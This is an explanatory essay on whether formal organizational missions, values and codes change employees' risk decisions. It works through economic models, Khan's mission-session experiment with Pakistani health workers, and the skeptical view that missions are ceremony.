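# Does a Formal Organizational Mission Change Employees' Risk Decisions?

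## Missions, charters and everyday risk decisions

An organization's mission is its formal account of what it exists to do. Companies, hospitals, charities and public agencies write mission statements, and many add a list of values, a code of conduct or a purpose clause in their founding documents. Alegre, Berbegal-Mirabent and colleagues (2018), in *The real mission of the mission statement*, date the practice to the early 1980s and conclude that organizations use mission statements widely but researchers have developed little theory about them. One hope is that an employee who could take a risky shortcut will remember the mission and not take it. Economists, psychologists and management researchers disagree about how often that happens, and some think a mission can make employees more likely to take the shortcut.

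Suppose a company with a mission statement about making products that are safe for everyone will launch a new product tomorrow. This afternoon one of its engineers finds that a safety test has failed, and nobody else has seen the result. The cause may be a faulty sensor on the test bench, or it may be a defect that will injure a customer. The engineer can rerun the test, which would take all night and might delay the launch, report the failure to the manager who approves the release, or mark the test as passed and go home.

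### From mission statement to legal charter

Four kinds of text, ranging from vague to binding, might affect the engineer's choice. A mission statement is a formal text setting out what the organization exists to do, such as "to build products that keep people safe". It contains no instruction about a failed test. Stated values are the principles an organization announces as its own, whether or not its staff act on them. One example, "safety before speed", is more relevant to the engineer's problem because it ranks the two things in conflict, but it doesn't specify what to do this afternoon or whom to tell.

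A code of conduct is a formal document that tells staff how to behave on several issues, through anything from general principles to specific rules. It might say, for example, "report every failed safety test to the release manager the same day". An engineer who has read that rule knows exactly when they are breaking it, and so does anyone who checks. A legal charter is the founding legal document and corporate form that set an organization's purpose and its directors' duties. It has legal force that a mission statement lacks, but it can also be the most remote of these texts from everyday work, because its duties fall on the directors and an engineer may never have read it.

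Other writers draw these distinctions differently. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, use "business code" for everything from a mission or credo through beliefs, principles and values to guidelines, procedures, standards and rules. They require only that the document be formal, have board approval and cover multiple issues, which excludes informal norms, however strongly employees share them. They also argue that loose definitions partly explain why research findings conflict. Some researchers treat a code as a set of conduct rules and others as a list of values, and we can learn little about one from a test of the other. A claim that codes work or don't work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of text the employees had.

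### What counts as a risk decision

A risk decision is a choice at work that raises or lowers the chance of harm to the organization or to others, such as skipping a check or staying silent about a fault. All of the engineer's options are risk decisions, including the rerun, which lowers the chance of harm. A choice counts as a risk decision regardless of its outcome, so letting the failure pass would still be one if the sensor proved faulty and the product was fine.

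Studies of missions and risk measure at least three different behaviors: financial risk-taking, rule-breaking and silence. Financial risk-taking means accepting a wider spread of possible gains and losses. Experimenters usually measure it by asking people to choose between lotteries or investments, for real or hypothetical money. A trader who buys volatile shares within the desk's limits takes a financial risk without breaking any rules.

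Evidence suggests that people's choices between lotteries are a poor guide to their behavior at the test bench. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or dangerous driving, and some gave them a task with money at stake. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17, which means that one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Correlations between measures of different types were around 0.1 or lower. The tasks covered only financial matters such as investment, gambling and insurance.

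Correlations between people don't establish the effect of a treatment, so a mission that changes lottery choices could in principle change safety checks too. But a lottery experiment alone cannot show that it does. Surveys of actual misconduct can also be unreliable. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the share of the differences between people's answers that was not random error. It was 0.91 for questions about how much people smoke, but only 0.18 for questions about how often they do unethical things.

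Rule-breaking is closer to the engineer's case. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes errors, which are unintended actions or decisions, from violations, which are deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure. An engineer who misreads the log and thinks the test passed has made an error, while one who reads it correctly and ticks the box anyway has committed a violation if the company has a rule about failed tests.

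People who deliberately break rules do not necessarily mean harm. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* traces the distinction between slips and deliberate violations to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Operators there undershot the required power level through a slip, then deliberately departed from safe operating procedures shortly before the explosions. They did so to get the plant into the right state for repeated tests of an electrical device. In *Human factors*, NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy safety regulator, says that violations in ordinary workplaces also tend to be well-intentioned, and that people commit them to finish or simplify a task. Some become routine, meaning that most people in the workplace commit them. The engineer who lets the failure pass may well only want to launch on schedule.

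Employees can stay silent without violating any rule. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines silence as withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from someone higher in the organization. If the engineer reruns the test overnight, gets a pass and tells nobody about the first result, the engineer has broken no rule unless the code requires a report. But the release manager then approves the product without knowing that it failed once, which matters if the fault is intermittent.

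### Influence and selection

Imagine two companies with 100 engineers each, one with a safety mission and one without. At the first, 80 engineers would report a failed test, compared with 60 at the second. The mission may explain the difference if years of hearing about safety changed the minds of engineers who would have kept quiet. That would be an influence effect, a change that a mission causes in people who already work for the organization.

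But the mission may not have changed anyone. Careful engineers may have applied to the first company because of its mission, and careless ones may have found it tiresome and left. That would be a selection effect, a difference that arises because a mission changes who joins, stays or leaves. If selection explained the whole difference, 80 engineers would still report the failure the day after the company dropped its mission statement.

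The mission may also have had no effect. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that the threat of legal action gives companies additional reasons to write a code. If the first company wrote its mission after a lawsuit, the lawsuit may have made its engineers careful. Kaptein and Schwartz prefer studies that measure the same companies before and after they adopt a code. Random assignment is better still. An experimenter can isolate the mission's influence by showing it to a random half of the current staff, and can see whom it attracts by including it in a random half of the job advertisements.

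The two effects call for different action from managers. Rewriting the mission statement a week before the launch can at most influence the people who will run the tests, because they have already been hired. Selection takes years of hiring, and a sudden expansion can undo it if the new employees come for the salary. Selection also may not increase the total number of careful engineers, since one company may simply attract them away from others.

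### Between the text and the outcome

A mission can prevent harm by influencing the engineer only if several things happen in order. The mission has to exist in writing, and the engineer has to know it and see that it applies to a failed test. The engineer then has to decide to report the failure and do so in the hours before launch. Finally, the report has to make a difference. If a manager reads it and launches anyway, the mission has not prevented harm, even if it influenced the engineer.

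Any of these steps can fail. Kaptein and Schwartz note that handing out a code does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Good experimental numbers exist for the step from intention to behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then checked what the participants did. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-to-large change, and behavior changed by 0.36. Behavior therefore changed a little more than half as much as intentions, and this measures only one of the steps. The theories tested came from social and health psychology, so the ratio is a rough guide for workplaces, where pressure from a boss or a deadline may widen the gap.

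Most studies of missions and codes measure one link between the text and its consequences, and readers must infer the rest. Studies that give employees a hypothetical dilemma measure intentions. Studies that ask staff whether their company behaves ethically measure perceptions, which may be wrong. Of the 79 studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 61% relied on such perceptions, and only four used more or less objective data on practice, such as recorded misconduct or civil actions against the company. A study of Schiphol Airport came close to measuring an outcome by tracking damage to company property before and after a new code, but such damage can also change for reasons unrelated to the code. None of the 79 studies included every factor between the text and its consequences.

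### A rule for the shortcut

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement is about. Let the engineer take the shortcut, which here means letting the failed test pass, when

*b* − *pF* − *s* − *m* > 0.

Here *b* is the engineer's personal gain from the shortcut compared with the best safe option, perhaps a night's sleep and a share of the launch bonus. The chance of being caught is *p*, and the penalty for being caught is *F*. The disapproval the engineer expects from colleagues and managers is *s*, and the discomfort of acting against the mission is *m*. The units are arbitrary, and the formula is not meant to describe a calculation that engineers do in their heads.

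The first half of the rule comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources, given the probability of conviction and the punishment. In his model, differences in benefits and costs were enough to explain who offends, without assuming that offenders have unusual motives. His equations did leave room for something like *m*, in a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to break the law.

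The other two terms have counterparts in *Laws and Norms*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025). Agents in their model choose whether to do the right thing, which in a firm could mean not shirking or not exploiting an opening for private gain. Doing it has a cost *c* and earns an incentive *y*, which may be avoiding a penalty. It also improves what other people infer about the agent's character and brings an inner satisfaction *ve*, where *v* measures how much the agent cares and *e* grows with the benefit to others, so far as the agent cares about consequences. Bénabou and Tirole list motivation for an organization's mission among the things that *v* can represent. An agent gains from the shortcut when *c* is greater than the incentive, the gain in esteem and the inner satisfaction together. This is the rule above, with *c* as *b*, *y* as *pF*, esteem as *s* and *ve* as *m*.

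Suppose *b* = 10, *p* = 0.2, *F* = 30 and *s* = 0. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the net gain from the shortcut is 10 − 6 = 4, and *m* must be at least 4 to stop it. If a bigger launch bonus raises *b* to 20, the net gain is 14 and *m* must be at least 14. Doubling *b* therefore more than triples the *m* that the mission must supply. The company could also keep *m* the same and improve its checks. With *b* at 10, catching one shortcut in three would remove the net gain. With *b* at 20, the company would have to catch two in three.

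| Situation | *b* | *pF* | *s* | *m* needed to stop the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Bigger launch bonus | 20 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Colleagues despise skipped tests | 10 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Colleagues resent whoever delays a launch | 10 | 6 | −3 | 7 |

People who think that missions motivate and attract staff believe that *m* is often large, either because the mission raised it or because the company hired engineers in whom it was already high. Those who regard missions as ceremony believe that *m* is close to zero, whatever the mission's wording. Others think that pay determines these decisions, so they expect *b* and *pF* to far outweigh the other terms. Researchers who stress the influence of colleagues and managers expect *s* to decide most cases. As the last row of the table shows, *s* can be negative, because a team that admires people who ship on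 time will approve of the shortcut.

The remaining view is that *m* can be negative. An engineer may feel that working for a worthy company has earned them some slack, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 workers in which 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced good works. An engineer may also believe that the product will save lives and that a day's delay betrays the mission. If *m* is −2 in the starting case, the shortcut is worth 6, compared with 4 at a company with no mission.

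The rule has no term for the chance that the product will hurt someone. Danger to customers affects the decision only through *F*, if the penalty grows with the damage, through *s*, if colleagues care about customers, or through *m*. When a shortcut is hard to detect and the team is indifferent, only *m* discourages the engineer from taking it. The size of *m* therefore matters more for rare, severe harms than for everyday slacking, which managers can usually see.

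Subtracting *pF* could mislead because it treats a 20% chance of losing 30 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 6, which is true only for someone indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and that people who dislike risk respond more to the rise in punishment.

The rule also treats its terms as independent, but in Bénabou and Tirole's model they are linked, because people draw conclusions from the incentives that those in charge choose. If managers begin to audit the test logs, *p* goes up. If the engineers then conclude that many of their colleagues must have been letting failures pass, the shortcut becomes less shameful and *s* goes down. If they conclude that failed tests are more dangerous than they had thought, *m* goes up. Which conclusion they draw depends on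 what they believe their managers know.

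## The case that a mission changes and attracts employees

Economists who expect *m* to be large in decisions like the engineer's have built formal models of both selection and influence. Recent field experiments have looked for both effects among employees.

### Hiring people who share the mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modeled selection as matching between workers and employers. Each employer needs a worker to carry out a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the project succeeds, and effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer cannot see effort, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. Some workers also value success for its own sake, by an amount θ that is highest when they share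 the employer's mission, lower when they prefer a different mission, and zero when the employer cares only about profit.

On top of the fixed wage, the worker expects to gain *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2, which is greatest when *e* = *b* + θ. Belief in the mission, θ, therefore raises effort as much as a bonus *b* of the same size. The employer keeps π − *b* from a success, and its best choice is *b* = (π − θ)/2, as long as θ is smaller than π and the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere.

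Suppose π is 0.6. A firm that cares only about profit pays a bonus of 0.30 and gets effort of 0.30. A worker who prefers a different mission, with θ = 0.1, gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.35. A worker who shares the mission, with θ = 0.3, gets a bonus of 0.15 and supplies effort of 0.45, which is 50% more effort than the profit-seeking firm gets, for half the bonus.

The result changes if the worker has a good offer from another employer. Effort then depends only on how good that offer is, so a mission that raises θ reduces the bonus the employer has to pay but does not increase effort.

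Besley and Ghatak use "mission" to mean any attribute of the work, not just a written text, that makes people value its success beyond the money, such as whether the employer is a charity or protects the environment. Their model assumes that workers can see which kind of employer they are dealing with, but real applicants have to guess, so a mission statement helps to match them only if it is accurate. In the model, people who joined for one mission also resist its replacement, so a company that hired for speed and later adopts a safety mission should expect its existing employees to object.

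### Turning employees into insiders

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, modeled how organizations influence what their members want. Their opening example is West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which cuts new cadets' hair and puts them in uniform on the first day. They argue that the academy aims to change what cadets want, until they think of themselves above all as officers and feel bad when they fall short of the ideal for an officer.

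In their model a worker's utility, meaning overall satisfaction, is

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t*|*a* − *e*|.

Here *y* is income, *e* is effort and *I* is the satisfaction of belonging to a group. Each group has an ideal level of effort, *a*, and a worker who departs from their group's ideal loses utility in proportion to *t*. Insiders identify with the firm and their ideal is to work hard, while outsiders don't identify with it and their ideal is to do as little as possible.

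Suppose, for example, that the effort of working hard lowers a worker's utility by 0.1 compared with coasting and raises the chance of a good result from 30% to 80%. The firm sees only the result, so it has to pay more for a good one. A worker with no feelings about the firm will work hard if the wage for a good result is at least 22% higher than the wage for a bad one. If *t* is 0.5, an insider needs a difference of only 11%, because coasting would also hurt the insider's self-image, while an outsider needs 35%.

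Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to gain most from building identity when effort is hard to observe and a lot depends on it at critical moments. The engineer alone with a failed test fits that description. But West Point has four years to work on its cadets, many of whom wanted to be soldiers before they arrived and would lose a lot by quitting. Few companies have that much time with their employees or that much control over them.

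Besley and Ghatak's worker values the project's success, and Akerlof and Kranton's insider acts in the firm's interest. In both models, a stronger mission gives employees more motivation to do whatever they think it requires, so neither model settles what a committed engineer would do about the failed test. Commitment is a reason to report the failure if the engineer thinks success means a product that injures nobody, but a reason to let it pass if success means getting a useful product to customers tomorrow.

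### Mission sessions for health workers in Pakistan

The most direct test of whether a mission changes employees comes from Haripur, a district of about one million people in northern Pakistan. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2025) reports an experiment with the district's health department, which employs 710 community health workers. All are women, and each serves about 156 households in her own community. Her job is to visit every household monthly to advise on birth control and nutrition, examine pregnant women and small children, and look for signs of tuberculosis. She earns a fixed salary of about 17,500 rupees a month however many visits she makes, and by Khan's account nobody leaves the job or gets fired. The workers had been in their posts for 15 years on average, and in the month before the experiment they visited about 37% of households.

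Khan divided them at random into five groups. The largest, with 267 workers, attended three monthly sessions of two to four hours each in early 2019. Some workers met alone with a facilitator and others met in groups of 20 to 30. At the first session, the workers wrote down what they thought the organization's mission was, then watched a video in which the District Health Officer, the senior official who oversees their work, said the mission was to "ensure no mother or child is left without basic health services". The facilitator asked whether this agreed with their own view and how it would affect their work. In the later sessions, they talked about moments on their rounds when they had felt connected to the mission. Every session also included refresher training in basic skills.

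A placebo group of about 177 workers received the refresher training without the mission. About 89 workers could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month, or 2.9% of salary. A similar number got both this bonus and the mission sessions, and the rest carried on as before.

Khan measured health workers' visits by surveying households rather than relying on the workers' own records. Each month a survey team asked ten randomly chosen households in every community whether the health worker had come in the previous calendar month. Over three months this produced 21,299 answers.

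In Khan's 2023 draft, the mission raised the share of households visited by 5.7 percentage points from 35.3%. The bonus raised it by 9.7 points, and the two together by 7.1. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in July 2025. The online appendix to that version gives slightly different numbers because it omits the draft's weighting of households and its adjustment for each worker's earlier performance, but the groups rank in the same order. Khan's *Personal Statement*, written after publication, gives the gains as 16% for the mission and 27% for the bonus, which are the draft's figures as proportions of 35.3%.

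| Group | Households visited (2023 draft) | Households visited (published appendix) | Health checks per visit | Health checks across all households | Households visited a month after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried on as before | 35.3% | 36.0% | – | – | 29.8% |
| Mission | +5.7 points | +4.8 points | +0.12 | +0.13 | +5.1 points |
| Bonus | +9.7 points | +10.2 points | +0.01 | +0.19 | +2.9 points |
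| Mission and bonus | +7.1 points | +6.9 points | +0.12 | +0.17 | +2.1 points |
| Placebo training | +1.3 points | +1.2 points | −0.01 | +0.02 | +1.5 points |

The health checks are reported in standard deviations. Those results and the final column come from the published appendix. The placebo group's gains could be due to chance. In the final column, only the mission group's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

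### How large the effect was

The mission had a real but modest effect. After the sessions, nearly six in ten households still got no visit in a given month. The refresher training may also account for a little of the gain. In the published appendix, the mission's effect is 3.6 points relative to the placebo group.

Khan tested a bonus alongside the mission, so we can roughly estimate what the mission was worth in money. If visits rise in proportion to the bonus, the mission had the same effect as a bonus of 240 to 290 rupees a month, or about 1.5% of salary. An engineer's share of a launch bonus could easily be worth more than that. A weakness of this comparison is that skipping a home visit is a smaller matter than releasing a product that may injure someone. Releasing the product might cause many times more discomfort, but we can't tell from Khan's data whether it would.

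The mission did more than the bonus for tasks that the bonus did not reward. In the draft, workers in the comparison group examined pregnant women on 35.9% of visits to them, and workers who had attended the mission sessions did so about 6 percentage points more often. Mission workers' tuberculosis screening rate was also about 5 points higher, compared with 36.0%. Workers who got only the bonus did no better than the comparison group on either check. Mission workers, but not bonus workers, also went to homes that were on average two minutes' walk farther away.

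These figures cover only households that the worker visited, so they measure how thorough each visit was. Across all households, the appendix shows that the bonus raised the index of checks by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the mission. Bonus workers were no more thorough, but they visited so many more homes that they examined more people. Khan's finding that only the mission improved unrewarded work therefore holds for the average visit but not for the total.

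Comparing only visited households could also mislead, since the sessions and the bonus changed which homes the workers visited. Khan calculated how far this could distort the results. The mission's effect stays between 4.8 and 7.1 points for prenatal checks and between 2.5 and 16.1 for tuberculosis screening, so it remains positive even on pessimistic assumptions. The bonus's effect on tuberculosis screening ranges from −6.4 to 20.9 points, which is too wide to be useful.

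The most puzzling result comes from the group that had both the mission and the bonus. In the draft, this group gained 7.1 points, less than the bonus achieved alone and less than half the 15.4 points expected if the two effects had added up. Khan's explanation is that the mission led workers to spread their effort. All three groups worked 15 to 17 minutes longer a day, but workers with both incentives were more thorough on each visit and passed up some of the bonus. The appendix supports this account, since these workers carried out about as many checks in total as the bonus group, but on fewer visits. The result is mildly encouraging for a company with a launch bonus, because it means a mission can draw some attention back to work the bonus doesn't reward, though value statements and piece rates may not combine in the same way elsewhere.

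The effect of a mission may also last longer than the effect of money. A month after the sessions and payments ended, the mission group was still 5.1 points ahead of the comparison group, while the bonus group's lead had shrunk to 2.9 points. But the lead of the group with both had fallen to 2.1 points, even though it had attended the same sessions. Perhaps losing the bonus discouraged those workers, or perhaps one month of answers for 89 workers is too little data to draw a conclusion.

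Khan also measured effects on children's health. In the comparison group, 28.7% of households with children reported a recent case of diarrhea. The rate was 7.3 percentage points lower in the mission group and 9.7 points lower in the bonus group. Khan calls the diarrhea results suggestive because the survey did not sample children representatively and used a looser definition of diarrhea than the World Health Organization's. The share of children with timely vaccinations, already 88.8%, rose by 3.8 points with the mission and 5.6 points with both the mission and the bonus.

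### What the video added

Khan's experiment is good evidence of an influence effect. Khan assigned workers to groups at random, and the department had hired them long before the experiment, so differences in who joined cannot explain the results. The sessions also seem to have changed how the workers thought. Those who attended were more likely to agree that the program's mission was close to their own thinking and that they would feel less attached to their job without that mission.

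But the workers in the comparison group belonged to the same program and had the same mission, which Khan notes the department did not emphasize in routine operations. The experiment therefore compares discussing a mission with not discussing it. A company that publishes a mission statement and never mentions it again resembles Khan's comparison group more than the group that attended the sessions.

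The message also came from a boss. In the video, the officer described the mission, praised the workers' services and said that they would continue their good work. A health worker who rarely hears from senior management might respond to the mission, to the praise, or to learning that a senior manager cares about home visits. No group saw the officer praise them without mentioning the mission, and no group discussed the mission without the officer. Khan suggests that workers like organizations whose leaders believe in the mission, and that the video showed them such a leader. On that explanation, the effect is at least partly a leadership signal, meaning that managers show what matters through what they do, ask about and reward.

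Khan ruled out some other explanations. Workers who attended the sessions felt no more closely monitored than the others. Private sessions raised visits by 5.4 points and group sessions by 5.8, so hearing colleagues endorse the mission seems to have added nothing. We can infer little from this comparison about an engineering team, however. The health workers have separate territories and no regular contact, so they had few chances to influence one another, and none of them depended on a teammate to finish a job on time.

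The costs fit Akerlof and Kranton's prediction that identity is most useful where effort is hard to observe. The mission sessions cost 349 rupees per worker, or about 39 for each extra visit. The bonus cost about 74 rupees for each extra visit, and more than half of that was spent checking whether the visits had taken place. Checking would be a bigger problem for a safety bonus, since an employer would have to pay people for the absence of accidents.

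Khan warns that the result may depend on the job having a natural mission. A health worker who is told that her job is to protect mothers and children can see on her next visit how her work does that. Khan leaves to future research how employees respond when their organization has no such purpose.

### Who joins and who leaves

Laboratory experiments have tested Besley and Ghatak's idea that shared missions make people work harder. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2016) surveyed participants about organizations weeks in advance, then randomly assigned them to work for one whose mission they supported or one whose mission they did not. Matched participants worked harder, and performance pay raised effort most among mismatched participants. Besley and Ghatak's model, *e* = *b* + θ, predicts the first result but not the second, because a bonus adds the same amount to everyone's effort.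 Because participants didn't choose their organization, the experiment shows what an employer could gain by hiring people who support its mission, but not whether a mission statement would attract them.

Recruitment is harder to study, and its effects depend on which applicants the employer hires. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the recruitment message for a new health care job across Zambia. Offering career opportunities attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were just as keen to help others, and they got the jobs and performed better once hired. An advertisement can therefore considerably change who applies without making the people hired any less caring, and presumably a mission-heavy advertisement could also attract caring people whom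 the employer never hires.

People seem willing to give up pay for work they believe in. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, insiders accept lower wages, and *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) cites eight studies as evidence that real workers do too. One recruited online workers to label images of tumor cells and told only some of them that the labels would help researchers identify the cells. In another, by Khan, callers asked health workers a year after the mission sessions whether they would compile a list of households with pregnant women or children, and for how much pay. In the comparison group, 61.4% were willing to do it unpaid. The mission sessions raised this by 10.5 percentage points, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. The callers introduced themselves as part of the program the worker had attended, so some workers may have been returning a favor.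 The workers expected the task to go ahead, but the pandemic prevented it.

When an employee takes a pay cut to join an organization, it shows how much they care about something there, but not what it is. One engineer may accept less money because the company is careful, another because its product is exciting. Safety may still benefit in either case, because someone who could earn more elsewhere has less to lose by opposing a manager who wants to launch.

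Missions can also affect who stays. *Meaning at Work* reports an experiment with 2,976 white-collar employees of a consumer goods multinational in 14 countries. The researchers invited a random half of them to the firm's "Discover Your Purpose" program, and 65.3% of those invited accepted. The program consisted of reading and reflection followed by a day-long workshop. Participants told one another stories about their childhoods, their hardest challenges and their successes. Each then wrote a sentence describing their purpose in life, such as "to be a firework artist", which the head of human resources had chosen. Finally, participants considered whether they could pursue their purpose in their current job.

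About 13.2% of employees not invited to the workshop left the firm each year, and the invitation raised that rate by 2.8 points. The gap opened after three months and did not close, so the workshop seems to have caused people to leave who would otherwise have stayed. Managers initially rated 10.4% of the comparison group below the expected standard, and the invitation cut the share of low performers by 2.6 points. Half of that reduction came from low performers leaving and half from people doing better in the same job.

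The workshop was about personal purpose, and the researchers stress that it differed from programs that teach employees the company's purpose, so it did not test a mission statement. It does show that getting existing staff to think about why they work can change who works there, as well as how hard they try. In the researchers' survey, employees who found less meaning in their work tended to earn more, as if the firm had to compensate them, and the workshop seems to have made some of them decide that the money was not enough to stay for. Fewer than half of the employees answered the survey, so this evidence is weaker than the records of who left.

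Whether departures leave a company with more careful staff depends on who leaves. The multinational lost people whom their managers rated poorly. If managers rate engineers on speed, the poorly rated ones may include those who insist on rerunning tests, and losing them would raise measured performance while making the products more dangerous. Departures can also work against a mission when the people who care most about it leave because they conclude that the organization has abandoned it, as some AI lab employees have done.

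The same study shows how a company can misread its own records. Before the experiment, the firm had offered the workshop to many employees, and its best performers, who were also the most likely to stay, were the most likely to attend. Attendance therefore went with higher retention in the firm's data, although the experiment found that an invitation made people more likely to leave. Similarly, if staff who attend a company's mission training break fewer rules, the training may not be the reason, because careful people may be more likely to attend.

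### Whether anyone measured caution

These experiments mostly measure how much work employees do. Khan's 2019 registration, *Mission-driven intrinsic motivation and performance of public workers*, lists household visits as the main outcome, followed by tuberculosis screening, vaccination camps, hours worked, prenatal and child examinations, and several measures of child health. *Meaning at Work* tracked departures, managers' ratings, pay, parental leave and well-being. Neither study recorded whether an employee reported a fault, refused an instruction or stopped a job that looked unsafe.

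Khan's tuberculosis results are the closest evidence on risk decisions. The mission made health workers less likely to skip a screening, and skipping one raises the chance that someone with the disease goes untreated and infects others. Screening a household took a few more minutes of a worker's day, but the department wanted it done and nobody was waiting for her to finish. The engineer, by contrast, has to hold up a launch that other people want. A mission that persuades employees to do more of what their boss asks may not persuade them to delay something the boss wants.

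Another study of health workers in Pakistan, Khan and Mustafi's *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (2026), measured something nearer to rule-breaking by comparing the visits workers reported with the visits they had made. About 36% of the reported visits had never happened. The share of false reports rose from roughly one in ten on Mondays to about two-thirds by Saturday, as the weekly deadline approached. These workers resemble the engineer more closely than those who skipped a screening, because they too faced a deadline and could put a false entry in a record that others relied on. But Khan and Mustafi tested pay as the remedy, and it reduced false reports.

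A researcher could combine the two designs by giving mission sessions to a random half of the workers and then checking the workers' Saturday reports against what households say. If the sessions reduced false entries as well as increasing visits, that would be much better evidence that a mission can restrain people under pressure. The study would also need a group that heard the same manager talk about honest reporting without mentioning the mission, to show whether workers were responding to the mission or the manager.

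## The case that stated missions and values are mostly ceremony

Skeptics think that most organizations with a mission statement resemble the health department in Khan's study, which had a mission but rarely mentioned it. They think the statement appears on the website and in the lobby but doesn't affect what the engineer with the failed test decides.

### Texts written for outsiders

The theory behind this view comes from a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan on formal structure as myth and ceremony. They argued that organizations adopt many policies, programs and procedures because governments, professions and the public regard them as marks of a properly run organization. Adopting them makes it easier to get money, customers and the benefit of the doubt, whether or not they improve the organization's work.

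A policy adopted to please outsiders may fit badly with the job. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations cope by decoupling, or keeping a lasting gap between what they formally say and what their members do. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely because inspection would expose the gap, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing the job properly.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the engineer's company writes its safety mission because a large customer buys only from suppliers that have one. The customer checks that the document exists and signs the contract. The executives may believe every word, but nobody has changed the launch schedule, the test procedure or the bonus.

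The spread of these texts fits the theory. Desmidt and Heene (2006), in *Methodology in mission statement research*, cite surveys in which more than 85% of North American companies had a mission statement. They attribute this popularity partly to consultants, business schools and the business press, and partly to how little time and money one seems to take. Outsiders sometimes demand one. For example, companies listed on the Philippine stock exchange must report every year whether they have a clearly defined mission and where the public can read it. Codes of conduct have spread too. Kaptein and Schwartz and a later paper by Kaptein report surveys in the 2000s in which the share of the world's 200 largest companies with a code rose from 52.5% to 87% within about four years.

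Useful practices also spread quickly, so the popularity of mission statements alone doesn't show that they are ceremony. The theory also predicts that whether a company has a mission statement will have little relation to how its employees behave, and researchers have tested this prediction mostly by looking at companies' profits.

### Asking the boss

Much of the early research could not have detected an effect on employees. Desmidt and Heene searched eight databases for work on mission statements published from 1987 to 2005 and found 514 relevant articles. They excluded 441 that contained no empirical research and another ten as unusable, which left 63.

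Of those 63 articles, 58 studied whole organizations and only five studied individuals. Researchers questioned people in 38 of the articles. They questioned top managers in 29 of those and staff at all levels in only four. Most of the survey studies relied on one person to describe the whole organization. A chief executive can say whether the company has a mission statement, but is a poor source on whether an engineer thinks about it during a test, especially if the chief executive wrote it.

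None of the 63 articles reported an experiment, and only one followed organizations over time. That study compared 304 public schools before and after they adopted mission statements in the 1991–92 school year. Desmidt and Heene doubted that any benefit would appear within the year or two it covered.

These weaknesses could bias the results in either direction. Top managers may exaggerate the benefits of a mission statement they commissioned. But a study that records only whether a company has a mission statement could understate the benefits, because it groups companies that discuss their mission every week with companies that have forgotten it.

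### A small link with profit, or none

Two summaries of research on mission statements and financial performance appear to conflict. *Investigating the association of mission statement and performance* (Lizares, 2022) cites a 2011 meta-analysis of 14 studies by Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, which found a "small positive relation" between the two. Rice Business' *Mission statements do nothing for corporate financial performance, research shows* describes a book by marketing professors Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar, who reviewed published research and concluded that the correlation was statistically zero. They cite a study of 59 companies, another of 136 large Canadian companies, and a meta-analysis covering 1,945 companies and managers.

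"Statistically zero" means that the researchers could not distinguish the correlation from zero, not that they showed it is zero. If the true correlation were 0.1, so that having a mission statement accounted for 1% of the variation in profit, a study of 59 companies would find a statistically significant link only about 12% of the time, and a study of 136 companies about 21% of the time. Two such studies would therefore probably find nothing whether the link is small or absent.

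The sample of 1,945 is more informative because, in a single sample of that size, any correlation above about 0.04 would be distinguishable from zero, although combining studies with different methods makes the estimate less precise. The two reviews may also have covered different questions. Mittal and Sridhar asked whether companies with a mission statement are more profitable, while the wider literature also examines what the statement contains and how the company developed it. Either way, an investor can infer almost nothing about a company's profits from the fact that it has a mission statement.

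Lizares found a more favorable result among 247 companies listed in the Philippines. Those that published a mission statement earned a higher return on the capital they employed, as did those whose statement mentioned customers. Companies whose statement mentioned society or their public image earned less. The study compared companies at one point in time, so well-run companies may be more likely to post a mission on their website.

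Even a reliable finding of no relationship between missions and profit would not show whether a mission changes the engineer's decision, because profit is an indirect measure of safety decisions. An engineer who reports the failed test and delays the launch may reduce this year's profit. If missions made employees more careful, the benefit might be fewer injuries and lawsuits, which few of these studies measured.

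### Advertised values and believed ones

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) did include lawsuits in their study, *The Value of Corporate Culture*. In 2011, they read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and grouped the values they found into nine categories. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70% each, while 15% of companies listed no values.

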